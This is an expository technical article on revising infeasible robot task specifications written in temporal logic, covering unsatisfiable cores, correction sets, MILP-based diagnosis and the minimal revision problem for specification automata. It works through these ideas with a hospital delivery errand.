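# Revising a robot's task specification when the task cannot be done

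## Infeasible tasks and what it means to revise them

Task planning in robotics means computing a sequence of movements and actions that reaches a goal a person has set. A map and a shortest-path search are enough for a single destination. An errand with several stops, an order between them, places to avoid and a deadline needs a more exact description. Many roboticists write it as a *specification*, a formal statement of everything a plan must achieve and avoid, because this makes it possible to guarantee that the robot's behavior meets it. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes a framework that takes a model of the robot, a class of environments and a task written in logic, and automatically generates a controller that is guaranteed to achieve the task under those assumptions.

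A specification is *infeasible* when no behaviour of this robot in this environment can satisfy it. Ordinary requests can easily be infeasible because the deadline is too tight, a door is locked, or two instructions that sound compatible conflict on a particular floor plan. Research on specification revision is usually about finding a small change to the specification that makes it achievable and keeps it close to what the person wanted.

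### An errand written as formulas

Take an invented errand with invented distances. A hospital delivery robot moves at 1 m/s, so that metres and seconds are interchangeable, and loading and unloading take no time. It starts at its dock with four requirements:

- P: collect medicine from the pharmacy before handing anything over.
- R: hand over inside the ward.
- D: hand over by 60 s.
- W: stay out of a corridor with a wet floor.

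The pharmacy is 20 m from the dock. The route from the pharmacy to the ward is 30 m through the corridor or 60 m by a dry route. The corridor's entrance is 15 m from the pharmacy. A separate 45 m dry route runs from the dock to the ward without passing the pharmacy.

Somebody has to turn this into formulas before a planner can use it: an engineer, a user with a graphical tool or, more recently, a language model. The first step is to choose atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment. Here they are *pharmacy*, *ward* and *corridor* (the robot is in that place) and *handover* (it is handing over). Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines such propositions with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators that put events in order: □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and U for "until". Three of the requirements come out like this:

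- W is □ ¬*corridor*: "always, not in the corridor".
- P is ¬*handover* U *pharmacy*: "no handover until the robot is at the pharmacy". "Until" also requires that the pharmacy visit really happens, so a robot that never leaves its dock fails P.
- R is □(*handover* → *ward*): "always, if there is a handover, the robot is in the ward".

Operators can be nested. Guo (2014), in *Cooperative Motion and Task Planning Under Temporal Tasks*, gave a small humanoid robot in a mock office the formula ◇(*red ball* ∧ ◇ *basket*) ∧ ◇□ *room one*. This requires the robot to eventually be at the red ball and, then or later, at a basket, and also to eventually be in room one and stay there. The order of the symbols matters, because ◇□ means "eventually for good", while □◇ means "again and again", which suits a patrol.

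LTL cannot express the deadline D because it orders events but has no clock. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Bounded Time Temporal Logic Specifications* (Maity and Baras, 2015) starts from this limitation. Signal temporal logic (STL) attaches time intervals to the operators and accepts numerical comparisons as propositions. D becomes ◇[0,60] *handover*, which means that a handover happens at some moment between 0 and 60 seconds. "Until" takes an interval in the same way, so ¬*handover* U[0,30] *pharmacy* would mean that the robot reaches the pharmacy within 30 seconds and hands nothing over before it gets there. If *d* is the remaining distance to the ward in metres, R can be written as □(*handover* → *d* ≤ 0), which gives the requirement a number that somebody can later adjust. The full specification is P ∧ R ∧ D ∧ W.

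### How the planner searches, and what its failure hides

The planner needs a finite model of the robot in its building. Guo divides the floor into regions and draws an arrow from one region to another only if a controller can drive the robot from any point in the first into the second in finite time, without entering a third. The planner also needs a specification automaton, a graph that accepts exactly the behaviours the specification allows. Its states record progress: pharmacy not yet visited, pharmacy visited, medicine handed over.

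The planner then searches through pairs that combine the robot's location with its progress through the task. A step from one pair to the next is allowed only if the robot can make the move and the automaton has a matching transition. LTL describes infinite behaviour, so a complete plan consists of a path from the start to an accepting pair and a loop that returns to that pair forever. For a robot that has finished its errand, the loop is just standing still. In Guo's nine-region office, the search took 0.03 seconds to find the best plan for the ball errand, which was to go along the corridor to the ball in room five, cross to the basket in room two, and return home.

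A deadline can be handled the same way if time is treated as part of the robot's location. Maity and Baras move the problem from the robot's workspace into what they call spacetime, where ordinary LTL is sufficient. For the hospital errand, each node of the search then also records the seconds elapsed. The robot reaches the pharmacy at 20 s. The branch towards the corridor ends at the corridor's mouth at 35 s, because W forbids the next step. On the dry route, the robot has covered 40 of the 60 metres from the pharmacy to the ward when the deadline passes. Turning back past the dock is longer, at 65 m. A robot that skips the pharmacy reaches the ward by 45 s, but P forbids the handover. The errand takes 80 s by the dry route and 50 s by the wet one, and since no other possibilities remain, the specification is infeasible.

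When a task cannot be done, classical methods stop and report that the problem is not feasible (Meyer and Dimarogonas, *Abstraction refinement and plan revision for control synthesis under high level specifications*), without telling the user why. *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) gives an example in which a robot has to tour several areas and return to its starting area while avoiding one of the others. The map shows an open route back. But a fast robot follows its planned path only loosely, so the planner keeps its guarantee by enlarging the areas to avoid and shrinking the areas to visit. The enlarged area blocks the return, but the user still sees an open route and is "entirely left in the dark".

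A person told only that "no plan exists" cannot know whether to ask for less, wait, fetch a key or report a fault. Guo points out that a reasonable task can come out as infeasible because the robot's model of the workspace is incomplete or wrong. The message is also the same for a near miss, such as an errand that would be 20 seconds late, as for a hopeless request, such as an errand to a ward in another city. A useful answer would identify the requirements that clash (an *unsatisfiable core* is a set of clashing requirements in which removing any one ends the clash), or offer a changed specification that the robot can meet.

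### Revisions and relaxations

A *revision* is any change made to a specification so that a plan can satisfy it. A *relaxation* is a revision that still allows every plan the old specification allowed. Formally, if *L*(φ) is the set of all behaviours that satisfy the specification φ, then φ′ is a relaxation of φ when *L*(φ) ⊆ *L*(φ′). Kim and colleagues consider only deletions of conditions from the specification automaton, which always satisfy this inclusion.

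For this definition to work, *L*(φ) must include behaviours that the robot cannot perform. If it held only behaviours the robot can perform, *L*(φ) would be empty for any infeasible specification. Because the empty set is a subset of every set, any change would then count as a relaxation. For the hospital errand, *L*(φ) includes the run of an imaginary robot that covers the dry route at 2 m/s and hands over in the ward after 40 s, so a relaxation must still accept that run.

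Many revisions fail this test. Suppose the handover moves from the ward to a locker beside the pharmacy. The robot can now finish in 20 s, but the 2 m/s run into the ward violates the revised specification. The user gains a plan but loses delivery to the ward as an acceptable outcome. After a relaxation, the original errand would still count as a success if a faster robot became available.

Terminology varies across the literature. Meyer and Dimarogonas use "specification revision" for methods that search for a more permissive specification, and "specification relaxation" for methods that keep the specification unchanged and look for the path that violates it least.

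Relaxations commonly drop a requirement, move a time bound or enlarge a region. Dropping one term of a conjunction always permits more behaviors. Whether changing a time bound or region relaxes the task depends on where it appears in the formula. A longer interval relaxes an "eventually", since the robot has more time to act, but tightens an "always", since the robot must satisfy the condition for longer. Similarly, enlarging the area where the robot may hand over relaxes the task, while enlarging a corridor it must avoid tightens it.

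In the hospital errand, a single change to any one of the four requirements is enough:

| Requirement | Revision | Route | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Deadline moves from 60 s to 80 s | Dock, pharmacy, dry route to the ward: 80 m | 80 s |
| P | No pickup | Dock directly to the ward: 45 m | 45 s |
| R | Handover up to 20 m short of the ward, counted along the dry route | Dock, pharmacy, first 40 m of the dry route: 60 m | 60 s |
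| W | Corridor allowed | Dock, pharmacy, corridor, ward: 50 m | 50 s |

Each of the four revisions relaxes just one requirement, so counting changes cannot rank them. The two numerical revisions are also as small as they can be, since a deadline of 79 s or a handover 19 m short would still fail.

They are hardly equivalent for the person waiting in the ward. Without the pickup, the robot arrives with an empty tray and still satisfies the specification, because *handover* is true whether or not there is anything to hand over. Moving the deadline is also quite different from deleting it. R only governs where a handover takes place, so without D the robot could visit the pharmacy, stay there for good and satisfy the rest of the specification.

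A person has to decide beforehand which requirements are *hard*, meaning they cannot be revised, and which are *soft*, meaning they can be revised at a stated penalty. Guo uses hard sub-specifications for safety and soft ones for performance, and *What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (2020) also plans with both kinds. If W is hard, three single changes could still make the errand feasible. If P is hard as well, which seems sensible for a medicine delivery, the choice is between a later handover and one outside the ward.

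In temporal logic, "safety" often refers to the form of a formula, and Guo's list of common task patterns gives "always avoid" as the safety pattern. In everyday use, a *safety rule* is a requirement meant to prevent harm, whatever its logical form. The formula □ ¬*corridor* is a safety rule in this sense if it protects patients from a skidding robot, but not if it only protects a clean floor from tyre marks. If the medicine is urgent, the deadline is a safety rule too, even though it is an "eventually" formula.

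### Changing the robot or its surroundings instead

Every fix in the table changes the specification, but one could instead change the robot or the hospital. A robot that moved at 1.34 m/s would complete the dry route in time. The current robot would too if an unlocked door shortened the stretch from pharmacy to ward to 40 m. Drying the corridor would not help, because the formula for W refers to the corridor and not to the water.

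In the opening example of *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010), a household robot in the living room is told to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. One could change the goal, the initial state or the set of actions the robot knows. The paper concentrates on the initial state and defines an *excuse* as a change to that state that would make the task solvable, such as "if the kitchen door were unlocked". Göbelbecker and colleagues argue that ignoring goals would not normally count as an explanation. They also bar changes to any fact that contributes directly to the goal, since otherwise the easiest excuse would be that the table was already tidy. Some excuses are better because they go deeper, so if the robot could open the locked door with a key, the missing key is a better excuse than the lock.

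Kim and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that nobody can modify the robot or its environment, so only the specification can change. I think the two premises suit different situations, and neither is more correct in general. An excuse is useful when someone nearby can make the change it calls for, such as unlocking a door with a key. A revision requires only permission, after which the robot can start at once.

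It is worth checking that a task is really infeasible before revising it. Planners usually search a simplified model of the robot, and Meyer and Dimarogonas note that a failure may come from too coarse a model. Splitting the model's regions more finely can reveal a plan for the original task.

### Origins of the problem

A related problem arose earlier in planning for space missions. Smith (2004), in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, considers telescopes and Mars rovers that receive more requests than time and energy allow, while the planners of the day would "terminate in failure unless the entire goal can be achieved". The planner must instead choose a valuable subset of the goals, which is hard because costs depend on the order of visits. In one of Smith's examples, a rover has eight units of energy and three experiments that use seven, five and five units if each is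 planned separately from the start. The rover can do two of them, even though their separate costs add up to more than eight, because they share the drive. Fainekos (2011), in *Revising temporal logic specifications for motion planning*, posed the revision problem for motion planning in temporal logic, which is to tell the user why a specification cannot be satisfied in a given environment and how to modify it. Kim (2019), in *Mission and Motion Planning for Multi-robot Systems in Constrained Environments*, separates this from planning with preferences, where many plans satisfy the specification and the planner picks the best. The 2011 method could easily find the smallest revision when the failure came from states the robot could not reach, but it did not find the smallest revision in general. Kim and colleagues then took up the harder case, in which the robot can reach every state but still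 has no plan.

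## Finding which requirements clash

Diagnosis identifies which requirements clash in a specification that no plan can meet. Choosing which of them to change is left to the next step, revision. Diagnosis narrows the search for a revision, because the task stays infeasible unless at least one of the clashing requirements changes.

### Why testing requirements one at a time fails

In the hospital errand, the robot can satisfy any one, two or three of its requirements, but not all four: visit the pharmacy before any handover (P), hand over only in the ward (R), hand over within 60 s (D) and stay out of the corridor (W). The simplest diagnosis, testing each requirement alone, would therefore miss the clash.

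Testing the requirements separately misses the clash because each test may rely on a different plan. The robot can satisfy D alone by handing over at its dock after zero seconds, and R alone by never handing over. In symbols, if some plan *u* satisfies φ₁ ∧ φ₂, then some plan satisfies φ₁ and some plan satisfies φ₂, but the reverse does not follow.

The feasibility filter in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) has this limit. It splits an STL formula into subformulas, computes the starting states from which the robot can satisfy each one, and accepts the mission if the robot's real starting state is in every one of these sets. This catches a subformula that is impossible by itself, such as a command to be in two distant areas at once. But two subformulas can both pass even when the robot cannot satisfy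 them together, a problem that Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote and leave to future work. Such a filter would accept the hospital errand, even if every test treated the wet corridor as an obstacle, because P, R and D are each compatible with W.

### Cores and correction sets

A clash can therefore involve a whole set of requirements. A set *M* is an unsatisfiable core if no plan satisfies all of its requirements, but removing any one of them leaves a set that some plan satisfies. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) uses the same definition for any finite set of constraints, and calls such a core a "minimal unsatisfiable subset" (MUS). Its method needs only an oracle, which is a solver that determines whether any given subset is satisfiable.

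For a robot, the planner can be the oracle. The map, the robot's speed and its starting position stay fixed in every test, so they do not appear in the core even though the clash depends on them. The planner's negative answers have to be reliable, because if it times out and the algorithm counts this as "no plan", the requirements in the reported core may not clash.

A core explains why the task fails, while a correction set is a set of requirements whose removal makes the rest satisfiable. A correction set is minimal if removing only part of it would not be enough. The hospital errand has a single core, {P, R, D, W}, so removing any one of these four requirements is enough.

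Now suppose the ward also wants the robot back for its next job, and adds a fifth requirement:

- C: hand over and be back at the dock by 90 s.

The formula for C has to mention the handover, because the robot starts at its dock and would satisfy ◇[0,90] *dock* without moving. If *delivered* is a proposition that becomes true at the first handover and stays true, then C is ◇[0,90] (*delivered* ∧ *dock*).

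The shortest way back from the ward is the 45 m dry route. Even if the robot takes the wet corridor on the way out, it hands over at 50 s and returns at 95 s. P, R and C therefore clash whether or not D and W are in force, so {P, R, C} is a second core. The robot can drive straight to the ward and back in exactly 90 s if P is dropped, or hand over at the pharmacy and be back at 40 s if R is dropped. There is no third core, because some plan satisfies any selection of the five requirements that contains neither of the two cores.

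### Finding one core

The deletion algorithm finds a core by removing requirements one at a time. After each removal it asks the planner whether the remaining requirements have a plan. If they still have none, the removed requirement was not needed for the clash and stays out. If a plan appears, the requirement goes back in. With the five requirements in the order P, R, D, W, C, the run is:

| Removed | Still in force | Does a plan exist? | Decision |
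|---|---|---|---|
| P | R, D, W, C | Yes: ward at 45 s, dock at 90 s | Put P back |
| R | P, D, W, C | Yes: handover at the pharmacy at 20 s, dock at 40 s | Put R back |
| D | P, R, W, C | No: the dry route ends at the dock at 125 s | Leave D out |
| W | P, R, C | No: the wet route ends at the dock at 95 s | Leave W out |
| C | P, R | Yes: no time limit remains | Put C back |

The result is {P, R, C}. The algorithm needs one planner call per requirement, plus one at the start to confirm that the full set is infeasible. That makes 21 calls for 20 requirements, whereas testing every subset would take more than a million.

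One pass is enough because removing a requirement never rules out a plan. P went back in because {R, D, W, C} had a plan. That plan also satisfies the smaller set {R, C}, so P is still necessary in the final core and doesn't need a second test.

The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries removing requirements. If it removes C first, it finds that the other four still clash, leaves C out and ends with {P, R, D, W}. Both results are minimal, meaning that neither contains an unnecessary requirement, but only {P, R, C} has the smallest possible number. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, knew of no practical algorithm for finding a smallest core. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021), which deals with constraint satisfaction problems (CSPs) in general, cites one from 2015.

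A single core may also not tell a user enough to revise the specification. A user who learns only of {P, R, C} might extend the return time to 95 s, just enough for the wet route. The planner would then fail again, because {P, R, D, W} still clashes.

### How cores and correction sets determine each other

A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the cores, and the cores are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction sets. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* attributes this duality to Reiter (1987) and to Liffiton and Sakallah (2008).

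The first half follows from two cases. If a removal takes nothing from some core, that whole core remains and its requirements still clash. If it takes at least one requirement from every core, no core remains intact. Some plan must then satisfy the remaining requirements, because the deletion algorithm would find a core in any set that no plan could satisfy.

In the extended errand, P and R each belong to both cores. D and W belong only to {P, R, D, W}, and C only to {P, R, C}. This gives four minimal correction sets:

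| Removed | What the robot can then do |
|---|---|
| {P} | Drive directly to the ward, hand over at 45 s with an empty tray, and return at 90 s |
| {R} | Hand over at the pharmacy at 20 s and return at 40 s |
| {D, C} | Collect the medicine, take the dry route and hand over in the ward at 80 s |
| {W, C} | Collect the medicine, take the corridor and hand over in the ward at 50 s |

Conversely, a set that hits all four must contain P and R. To hit {D, C} and {W, C} as well, it needs either C or both D and W. The minimal sets that do this are the two cores, {P, R, C} and {P, R, D, W}.

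A robot that chose the correction set with the fewest requirements would remove P or R. Either choice defeats the purpose of the errand, whereas removing either of the two larger sets still gets medicine to the ward. If the user declares P and R hard, only the two larger sets remain. Removing either one still gives up more than necessary, because it deletes C entirely when the wet route would need only five more seconds.

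Listing every core can take much more computation than finding one. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) describes CAMUS, an algorithm that first computes all minimal correction sets and then derives the cores as hitting sets. The number of correction sets can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. Ten separate pairs of clashing requirements have only ten cores but 1,024 minimal correction sets, one for each way of choosing a requirement from every pair. CAMUS would have to find all 1,024 before it produced its first core.

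DAA, another algorithm described there, tests hitting sets of the correction sets it has found so far. Suppose it has found {P} and {R} in the hospital errand. Their hitting set {P, R} has a plan, so it is not a core and some correction set must still be missing. Adding requirements for as long as a plan exists might give {P, R, D}. The remaining requirements, {W, C}, form a new correction set. The next hitting set could be {P, R, C}, which has no plan and is therefore a core, even though DAA has not yet found the correction set {D, C}. DAA avoids the long wait, but computing the hitting sets takes a lot of computation, and nothing guarantees how quickly new cores appear.

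### Tracing a clash in a mixed-integer program

A planner that works with continuous positions and speeds may have hundreds of constraints, most of them generated automatically. To diagnose specifications in this setting, Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), translate the STL formula and the vehicle's dynamics into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

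The translation divides time into steps. A speed limit under "always" becomes an inequality at every step. An "eventually" needs variables, each either 0 or 1, to select a step at which the condition holds. With one-second steps, D in the hospital errand would need 61 of these variables, and at least one would have to equal 1.

If the program is infeasible, a standard solver can return an *irreducibly inconsistent system* (IIS). This is a core made of inequalities, an infeasible set that becomes feasible when any one of them is removed. An IIS alone is not much use to a person, because an entry may be only an upper limit on the speed at step five. Ghosh and colleagues therefore trace each inequality back to the numerical condition in the formula that produced it, and to the times at which this condition matters. They then collect all the inequalities that come from the same conditions, including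 those outside the IIS, because a repair has to change the condition itself.

In one of their examples, two cars approach an intersection at right angles, each starting from rest 1 m before its centre. The other car accelerates at 2 m/s². The specification requires the controlled car to accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s², and never to be in a one-metre box around the centre at the same time as the other car. The controlled car can easily meet either requirement alone, but not both, because the other car occupies the box from about 0.71 s to 1.22 s. At a constant 2.5 m/s² the controlled car is there from 0.63 s to 1.10 s, and at 1.5 m/s² from 0.82 s to 1.41 s. The diagnosis returns both requirements and leaves the user to choose whether to shrink the box or let the car accelerate more gently.

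Removing one inequality from an IIS may not make the whole program feasible, since there may be other clashes. Ghosh and colleagues therefore loosen the conditions found so far and diagnose again if the program is still infeasible. In the extended hospital errand, the first diagnosis might yield {P, R, C} and the second {P, R, D, W}. In the worst case, this method requires solving as many programs as there are elementary conditions in the formula.

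They also tested the method on two simulated traffic scenes. In the first, a car changing lanes could no longer avoid a car coming up from behind. The solver took 2 s, including 1.4 s to find the inconsistent systems, which contained 39 constraints in total. In the second, a car turning left was still waiting in the intersection for oncoming traffic when the light turned red. This took 5 s, including 2.2 s to find the inconsistent systems, which contained 56 constraints. These times are acceptable for an engineer debugging a specification at design time, which is the use Ghosh and colleagues intend. They are too long for a moving car, since the lane change became infeasible only 1.2 s after it began.

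### When the clash depends on the environment

Some specifications can be met under some conditions but not others. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, an aircraft loses one generator and the controller has to restore power to an essential circuit within 100 ms. Each switch may take up to 80 ms, and the controller has to confirm that one switch is open before it closes another. The controller can meet the deadline if the switches are fast enough, but if both take 80 ms, the circuit is without power for 160 ms.

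Raman and Kress-Gazit study this kind of clash for robots that react to their sensors. They write the task as φₑ ⇒ φₛ, which means that if the environment behaves as φₑ assumes, the robot must do what φₛ requires. The task is *unsatisfiable* if the robot fails in every environment, and *unrealizable* if some environment that φₑ allows can make it fail. In either case the specification is *unsynthesizable*, meaning that no controller can guarantee the task. A *minimal unsynthesizable core* is a part of φₛ that no controller can guarantee under φₑ, although a controller exists for every smaller part of it.

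The commands "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" are compatible until the person walks into the kitchen. Raman and Kress-Gazit built a tool in which the user plays the robot against an adversarial environment. If the user attempts a forbidden move, the tool displays the sentence that forbids it. In another example, the robot must cross a building to reach a goal, keep its camera on, and stay out of one room while it senses a person. If it always senses a person, it can never reach the goal. An earlier version of their analysis highlighted the goal and every safety requirement, including the irrelevant one about the camera, which the core leaves out.

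Raman and Kress-Gazit find cores in two ways. The first is to copy the requirements once for each time step, up to a fixed number of steps, and give the result to a Boolean satisfiability solver. The solver returns a core, which the program maps back to the user's sentences. If the number of steps is too small, the core can omit the real obstacle. Suppose a robot must go from the kitchen to a distant room without using the west hall, and the analysis covers only three steps, which is too few to reach the room even through the hall. The core then contains only the layout of the building and omits the ban on the hall. They know of no efficient way to choose the number of steps in advance, and used 15 for most of their examples.

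The second way is the deletion algorithm, which runs one synthesis check for each safety requirement. It needs no fixed number of steps, but each check can be slow because its running time grows with the cube of the number of states, and every additional proposition doubles that number. Most satisfiability calls in the reported examples took less than a millisecond, although one variant took about a minute per call.

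The original hospital errand becomes unrealizable if W changes to "if the floor sensor reports water, stay out of the corridor". On a dry day the robot hands over at 50 s, and on a wet day it has no plan. The core still consists of all four requirements, but another possible change is now to add the assumption that the floor is dry. Raman and Kress-Gazit hold the assumptions fixed and look only at what the user asked of the robot, while other researchers search for assumptions that would make a controller possible. Such an assumption needs good evidence, because the resulting controller guarantees nothing when the floor is wet.

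### Excuses in classical planning

Classical planning describes the world as a set of facts and each action by the facts it needs and changes. In this setting, the "excuses" of Göbelbecker and colleagues are the counterpart of correction sets. They change the starting facts and keep the goals.

An excuse, like a correction set, has to resolve every core. In the extended hospital errand, the unlocked door that shortens the way from the pharmacy to the ward to 40 m is therefore no longer a sufficient excuse. The robot makes the handover in time but returns at 105 s, so {P, R, C} still clashes. A door that shortened the same stretch to 25 m would resolve both cores, with a handover at 45 s and a return at 90 s.

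Göbelbecker and colleagues also consider tasks that fail because their descriptions are incomplete or incorrect. Gragera and Pozanco (2023), in *Exploring the Limitations of using Large Language Models to Fix Planning Tasks*, create such tasks by deleting facts. In a block-stacking problem, they delete the fact that the robot's hand is empty, which makes the task unsolvable. The excuse "if the hand were empty" would then point to a missing line in the input file, and nothing in the world would have to change.

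Gragera and Pozanco also describe a method by Sreedharan and colleagues (2019) that is closer to finding a core. It shows the user which subgoals the robot cannot reach. An unsolvable task has no plan to extract subgoals from, so the method takes them from a simplified version of the task that can be solved.

The deletion algorithm does not carry over directly to excuses, because changing a fact can rule out a plan that was possible before, whereas removing a requirement never can. Opening a door that swings into a passage may clear one route and block another, so a planner has to test changes to the starting situation in combination.

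## Removing the fewest conditions from a specification automaton

Dropping a whole requirement often gives up more than necessary. In the hospital errand, for example, dropping the deadline D also removes any duty to hand over. Kim and colleagues make smaller changes by editing the specification automaton itself. They look for the smallest set of elementary conditions whose deletion gives the robot a plan, and call this the *minimal revision problem*.

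### What the method may delete

Every transition of the automaton has a condition made of literals, such as *ward* or ¬*corridor*. A slightly simplified automaton for the errand, in which the robot hands over only once, has the states *start*, *loaded* and *done* (accepting). The robot's model again records elapsed time, and the proposition *late* becomes true after 60 s.

| Transition | Condition |
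|---|---|
| start → start | ¬*handover* ∧ ¬*corridor* |
| start → loaded | *pharmacy* ∧ ¬*handover* ∧ ¬*corridor* |
| loaded → loaded | ¬*handover* ∧ ¬*corridor* |
| loaded → done | *handover* ∧ *ward* ∧ ¬*late* ∧ ¬*corridor* |
| done → done | ¬*handover* ∧ ¬*corridor* |

The planner searches a graph called the *product* of this automaton and the robot's model. Each node pairs a robot state with an automaton state. For the errand, no path leads from the initial node to an accepting node.

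Each edit may only delete a literal from the condition on one transition. The automaton keeps its states, initial state, accepting states and list of transitions. If a condition has alternatives joined by "or", each alternative has its own literals. Deleting the last remaining literal of an alternative means the transition can be taken everywhere. Kim and colleagues first replace contradictions such as *a* ∧ ¬*a* with "false" so that a deletion cannot make an impossible transition possible.

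The distance between the old automaton and the new one is the total number of literals deleted across all transitions and all alternatives. A smallest revision has the smallest distance of any revision that gives the robot a plan.

Other edits would also relax the specification, such as changing the condition ¬*a* ∧ *b* to (¬*a* ∧ *b*) ∨ *c*. Kim and colleagues exclude this because a user should see which existing condition is removed, and *c* is a new condition that might override both of the others. They keep the automaton's states fixed so that they can treat the whole problem as a search through one unchanging graph.

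The errand's automaton contains 13 literals, and deleting any one of these four makes the errand possible: ¬*late* or *ward* on loaded → done, *pharmacy* on start → loaded, or ¬*corridor* on loaded → loaded. The robot can then use the same routes as when the user drops D, R, P or W entirely.

Deleting ¬*late* removes the deadline but keeps *handover* in the condition, so the robot still has to deliver. The method can only remove the deadline, not extend it from 60 s to 80 s.

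All four revisions have distance 1. The basic distance treats a condition that sends the robot to a place the same as one that keeps it out, so deleting the ban on the wet corridor adds as much distance as deleting the visit to the ward. Kim and Fainekos (2014) later gave the literals different weights in *Revision of Specification Automata under Quantitative Preferences*.

The number of deletions also depends on how an engineer writes the specification. If the engineer had described the ward as *third floor* ∧ *east wing*, allowing a handover at the pharmacy could take two deletions instead of one. A rule can also require more deletions when the robot breaks it at several stages of the task. A robot that came back through the corridor after the handover would need a second deletion, because the ¬*corridor* on the transition done → done is a separate literal.

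### Blocked edges and shared costs

Kim and colleagues add *blocked edges* to the product to search for a revision. A blocked edge pairs a step that the robot could physically make with an automaton transition whose condition fails at the step's destination. Its label lists the transition and the literals that fail. Deleting exactly these literals opens the edge. If the condition has several alternatives, the graph has a separate branch for each, so every edge has a single set of literals.

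This resembles a shortest-path problem in which open edges have weight 0 and a blocked edge's weight is the number of literals in its label. The difference is that a literal needs deleting only once, even if it blocks several edges on the path. Suppose the robot's model divides the corridor into three cells of 5 m. On the way to the ward, the robot crosses three blocked edges, all labelled with the literal ¬*corridor* from the transition loaded → loaded. The edge weights add up to 3, but only one literal has to be deleted.

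If Λ(*e*) is the set of literals on edge *e*, the cost of a path is therefore the size of a union:

cost(*e*₁ … *e*ₙ) = |Λ(*e*₁) ∪ … ∪ Λ(*e*ₙ)|

Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, keeps only the shortest route to each node. This works when the length of the rest of the path doesn't depend on how the node was reached. It does depend on that when the length is the number of literals in a union of deleted sets. If a route has already deleted the set *A* and the rest of the path requires deleting the set *C*, the route adds only the literals in *C* that are not in *A*. A route that has deleted more literals so far can therefore end with fewer deletions in total, if those literals include ones that the rest of the path requires.

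### Why an exact solution is hard

Kim and colleagues prove that this dependence makes the problem NP-complete, so no known algorithm always finds the smallest revision in time polynomial in the size of the graph. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof turns a well-known hard problem into a question about routes. The known problem, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false makes a set of clauses true, where each clause joins three literals with "or", as in *x*₁ ∨ ¬*x*₂ ∨ ¬*x*₃. Imagine a road that first passes one fork for each of the *n* variables and then one fork for each clause. Closed gates block every branch:

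- At a variable's fork, one branch has a "true" gate and the other a "false" gate. Opening either costs 1.
- At a clause's fork, there are three branches, each with a gate for one of the clause's literals.
- Opening the "true" gate of *x*₁ also opens, at no extra cost, every clause gate marked *x*₁. Opening its "false" gate opens every gate marked ¬*x*₁.

Suppose the traveller can open at most *n* gates. Each of the *n* variable forks needs at least one open gate, so the traveller must open exactly one per variable to pass them all, and this choice fixes every variable as true or false. The traveller can then pass a clause's fork only if the choice makes at least one of its literals true. The traveller can therefore reach the end of the road exactly when all the clauses can be true together, so a fast method for finding the route that needs the fewest open gates would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

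Removing one literal can unblock several edges that share it. If each edge had to be unblocked separately, Dijkstra's algorithm would easily find the path that requires the fewest removals.

In earlier work, Kim and colleagues obtained exact answers by translating the problem for a satisfiability solver. Even with a good solver, they could handle only small systems, such as a single robot in an environment of medium complexity.

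### A search that carries sets

One heuristic proposed for larger problems is based on Dijkstra's algorithm. At each node it stores the set of literals deleted on the best route found so far, rather than a number.

1. The initial node gets the empty set. All other nodes count as unreached.
2. The algorithm picks the unprocessed node *u* with the smallest set. For every edge from *u* to a node *v*, it forms the union of *u*'s set and the edge's label. If this union is smaller than the set stored at *v*, it replaces that set.
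3. When no reachable node is left to process, every accepting node within reach has a set that opens a route to it.
4. From each of these accepting nodes, the algorithm starts a second search for a loop back to the same node. The literals already deleted on the way there are free in this search.
5. It returns the smallest combined set for a route and its loop.

The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph and finds a permitted revision that gives the robot a plan if one exists. It may not find the smallest such revision, because it keeps only one set of removed conditions per node and chooses that set by size alone. The second search may also miss the smallest revision, because it starts from a route chosen without considering the loop.

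A six-node example shows how this goes wrong. The initial node is *v*₁, the accepting node is *v*₆, and the literals are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first search ends with these sets:

| Node | Literals deleted on the stored route |
|---|---|
| *v*₁ | none |
| *v*₂ | *a* |
| *v*₃ | *a*, *c* |
| *v*₄ | *a*, *b* |
| *v*₅ | *a*, *b*, *d* |
| *v*₆ | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |

The algorithm processes *v*₂ first, because its set has only one literal, and from there reaches *v*₄ with {*a*, *b*}. The route to *v*₄ through *v*₃ requires deleting at least *a* and *c*, which is no smaller a set, so the algorithm keeps {*a*, *b*}. But the path onward from *v*₄ requires deleting both *c* and *d*. The stored route therefore requires four deletions in total, while the route through *v*₃ requires only *a*, *c* and *d*.

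The error can grow without limit. Kim and colleagues construct a chain of *m* junctions where the robot chooses between two branches. One branch at junction *i* requires removing a literal πᵢ that occurs nowhere else, while the other requires removing the same two literals at every junction. For example, a robot might either break a small local rule at every junction or break two general rules that cover the whole building.

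Before the first junction, the robot has to delete one literal, π₀. At the first junction, the local branch brings the total to two and the general branch to three, so the algorithm chooses the local one. At the second junction, the totals are three and four, and it chooses the local branch again. It never deletes the two general literals, because at each junction the general branch requires one more deletion than the local one. After *m* junctions it has deleted *m* + 1 literals, or 101 for 100 junctions, although three deletions would have been enough for the entire chain.

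### The factor-2 guarantee

Kim and colleagues prove that, for one class of graphs, the heuristic deletes at most twice as many literals as necessary. These are planar directed acyclic graphs "where all the paths merge on the same node". A planar graph can be drawn without crossing edges, and an acyclic graph has no loops.

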